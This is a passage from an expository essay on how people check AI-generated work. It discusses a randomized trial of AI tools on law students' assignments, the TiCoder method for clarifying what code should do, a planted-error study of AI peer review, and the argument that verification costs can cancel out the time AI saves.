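The best experiment on legal work is a randomized trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). In it, 127 second- and third-year law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter, analyzing a complaint and writing a non-disclosure agreement. They did each assignment with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool from vLex that searches real legal sources. Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024).

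| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8–15% | about 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The first two rows come from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), and the count for work without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). All describe the 2025 draft. vLex has an obvious interest in the comparison, although law firms and the two universities paid for the trial.

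These gains were new. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

The gains in quality came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing. Evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on an assignment where students analyzed a single document they were given. Because the writing improved more reliably than the accuracy on most assignments, a supervisor who judges a draft partly by how it reads may overestimate its accuracy.

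The 11 hallucinations in the o1-preview work all got past a student who could have checked them. But the researchers counted only the hallucinations left in the finished work, not those the students had removed, so the trial doesn't measure how often people catch errors. The numbers are also small. If the students did equally many assignments with o1-preview and without AI, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about one time in eight. As for the four hallucinations in the group without AI, either students make such mistakes unaided or a few of them used AI anyway.

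Reviewers need to understand the law well enough to spot mistakes, and some teachers fear that AI will erode that understanding. Four Minnesota law professors, including Schwarcz, published a second trial in April 2026. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that about 100 students took part, and that using AI in the early stages didn't reduce their later grasp of the legal principles. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who had used AI early even did better afterwards without it. One experiment can't show how years of relying on AI would affect lawyers' understanding of the law.

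### Helping programmers judge code

A programmer who reviews AI-written code has to work out what it does and compare that with what they wanted. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, a tool that breaks this job into small questions.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". This could mean exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`, or any number, as in `aa_bb_cc`. TiCoder handles it like this:

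1. A language model writes several versions of the function and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
3. It picks the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks the user about it, for instance whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the versions that disagree.
5. It asks further questions if necessary, then shows the remaining versions together with the tests that the user approved.

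To rank a test, TiCoder counts the versions that pass it and the versions that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger. If five of ten versions pass, the test scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the test scores 1/9, and the likelier answer may eliminate only one.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that fifteen programmers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and with less mental effort by their own account. The effect is large, but the group was small and worked on short benchmark problems. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test with simulated users, in which the share of problems where the model's first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions to the user. However, the simulated users never made a mistake, because their answers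 came from a correct solution.

TiCoder probably helps because it is easier to say what a function should return for one input than to understand the whole function. It works less well when all the versions of the code misread the request in the same way. Every test then gets the same result from all of them and scores zero, so the ranking can't single out a test that would reveal the problem. Fakhoury and colleagues add that the method may fail on complex software, where users can't easily tell whether a test is right.

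### Counting planted errors

A direct way to measure reviewers is to plant known errors and count how many they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors because they objected to more things.

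These reviewers were machines, so the figures don't show how well people would do. The figures suggest that a second reviewer can add a lot if the two tend to miss different things, which is what Wingate is counting on with a second clerk. They also suggest that the arguments dropped from AI-written briefs will be among the hardest faults to find.

The closest thing to an error count for human reviewers comes from VeriContest, where experts missed 60 weak postconditions even though the statements they read were short and precise. Nobody recorded how many errors they caught, so the catch rate is unknown.

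### What checking costs

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued in 2025 that the work of checking AI output can cancel out the time that AI saves. Models produce text that may have no basis in fact, and lawyers have strict duties to the court, so the more work a lawyer hands to AI, the more the lawyer has to verify by hand. Yuvaraj calls this the verification-value paradox and concludes that the net benefit to lawyers will often be negligible.

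On an assignment that takes five hours without AI, the time savings that Schwarcz and colleagues measured for o1-preview come to 36 to 84 minutes. Those figures already account for any checking the students did. If proper checking meant reading more cases at ten minutes each, four to nine extra cases would use up the whole saving. Much of the apparent saving from an AI draft comes from not yet having read the cases, which a lawyer researching by hand would have read by the time the brief was finished.

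The argument is weaker where AI replaces more of the work. If a tool like CoCounsel finishes a six-hour task in minutes, a lawyer could spend four hours checking the result and still save almost two hours. But checking would then take up nearly all the remaining time, so a faster model would not help much.

The main reply to Yuvaraj is that people don't have to check everything by hand, because software can settle some of the questions. Reading the 45 cases cited in one of the *Ayinde* proceedings would take seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. A citation lookup would have removed the 18 invented ones almost at once, leaving four and a half hours of reading. TiCoder similarly leaves people less to check in code, and a solver can do the same for a contract question by reducing it to one doubtful assumption.

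Narrowing the reviewer's task helps only if the automated part is reliable and the reviewer knows what it doesn't cover. A lawyer benefits from an automated lookup if they use the time saved to read the remaining cases. But if they take a lookup that finds no problems as a sign that the brief is sound, they have made an error of omission and may do less checking than before.

### What the reviewer has to read

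How far software can narrow the reviewer's job depends on the field:

| Work | What software can settle | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Whether the proof is valid | The statement and its definitions |
| Verified program | Whether the code meets its specification | The specification, and any code that the proof doesn't cover |
| Tax calculated in Prolog | The result, once the rules and facts are in the program | The translated rules and the client's facts |
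| Legal brief | Whether the cases exist and the quotations match | The reasoning in each cited case, the facts, and anything missing |

Yuvaraj's argument fits the last row best and the first row worst. When the Riemann Hypothesis proof appeared, nobody had to read its 17 million lines, because the statement was short and already part of Mathlib. This advantage is smaller for the classification of finite simple groups, whose reviewers face about 5,600 lines of definitions. But those definitions stay the same, so many people can check them over the years, and everyone who uses the theorem benefits. Each brief is new, and few people besides the judge and the lawyers on each side will ever read it closely.

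Opposing lawyers have been the most effective reviewers in several of these cases, finding the errors in *Mata*, in the CPS prosecution and in both withdrawn orders. They have a strong reason to look for mistakes and no reason to trust the document, which makes them less prone to automation bias than the people who produced it. But they see it only after someone has filed or issued it, and a person without a lawyer may have nobody to check it for them.
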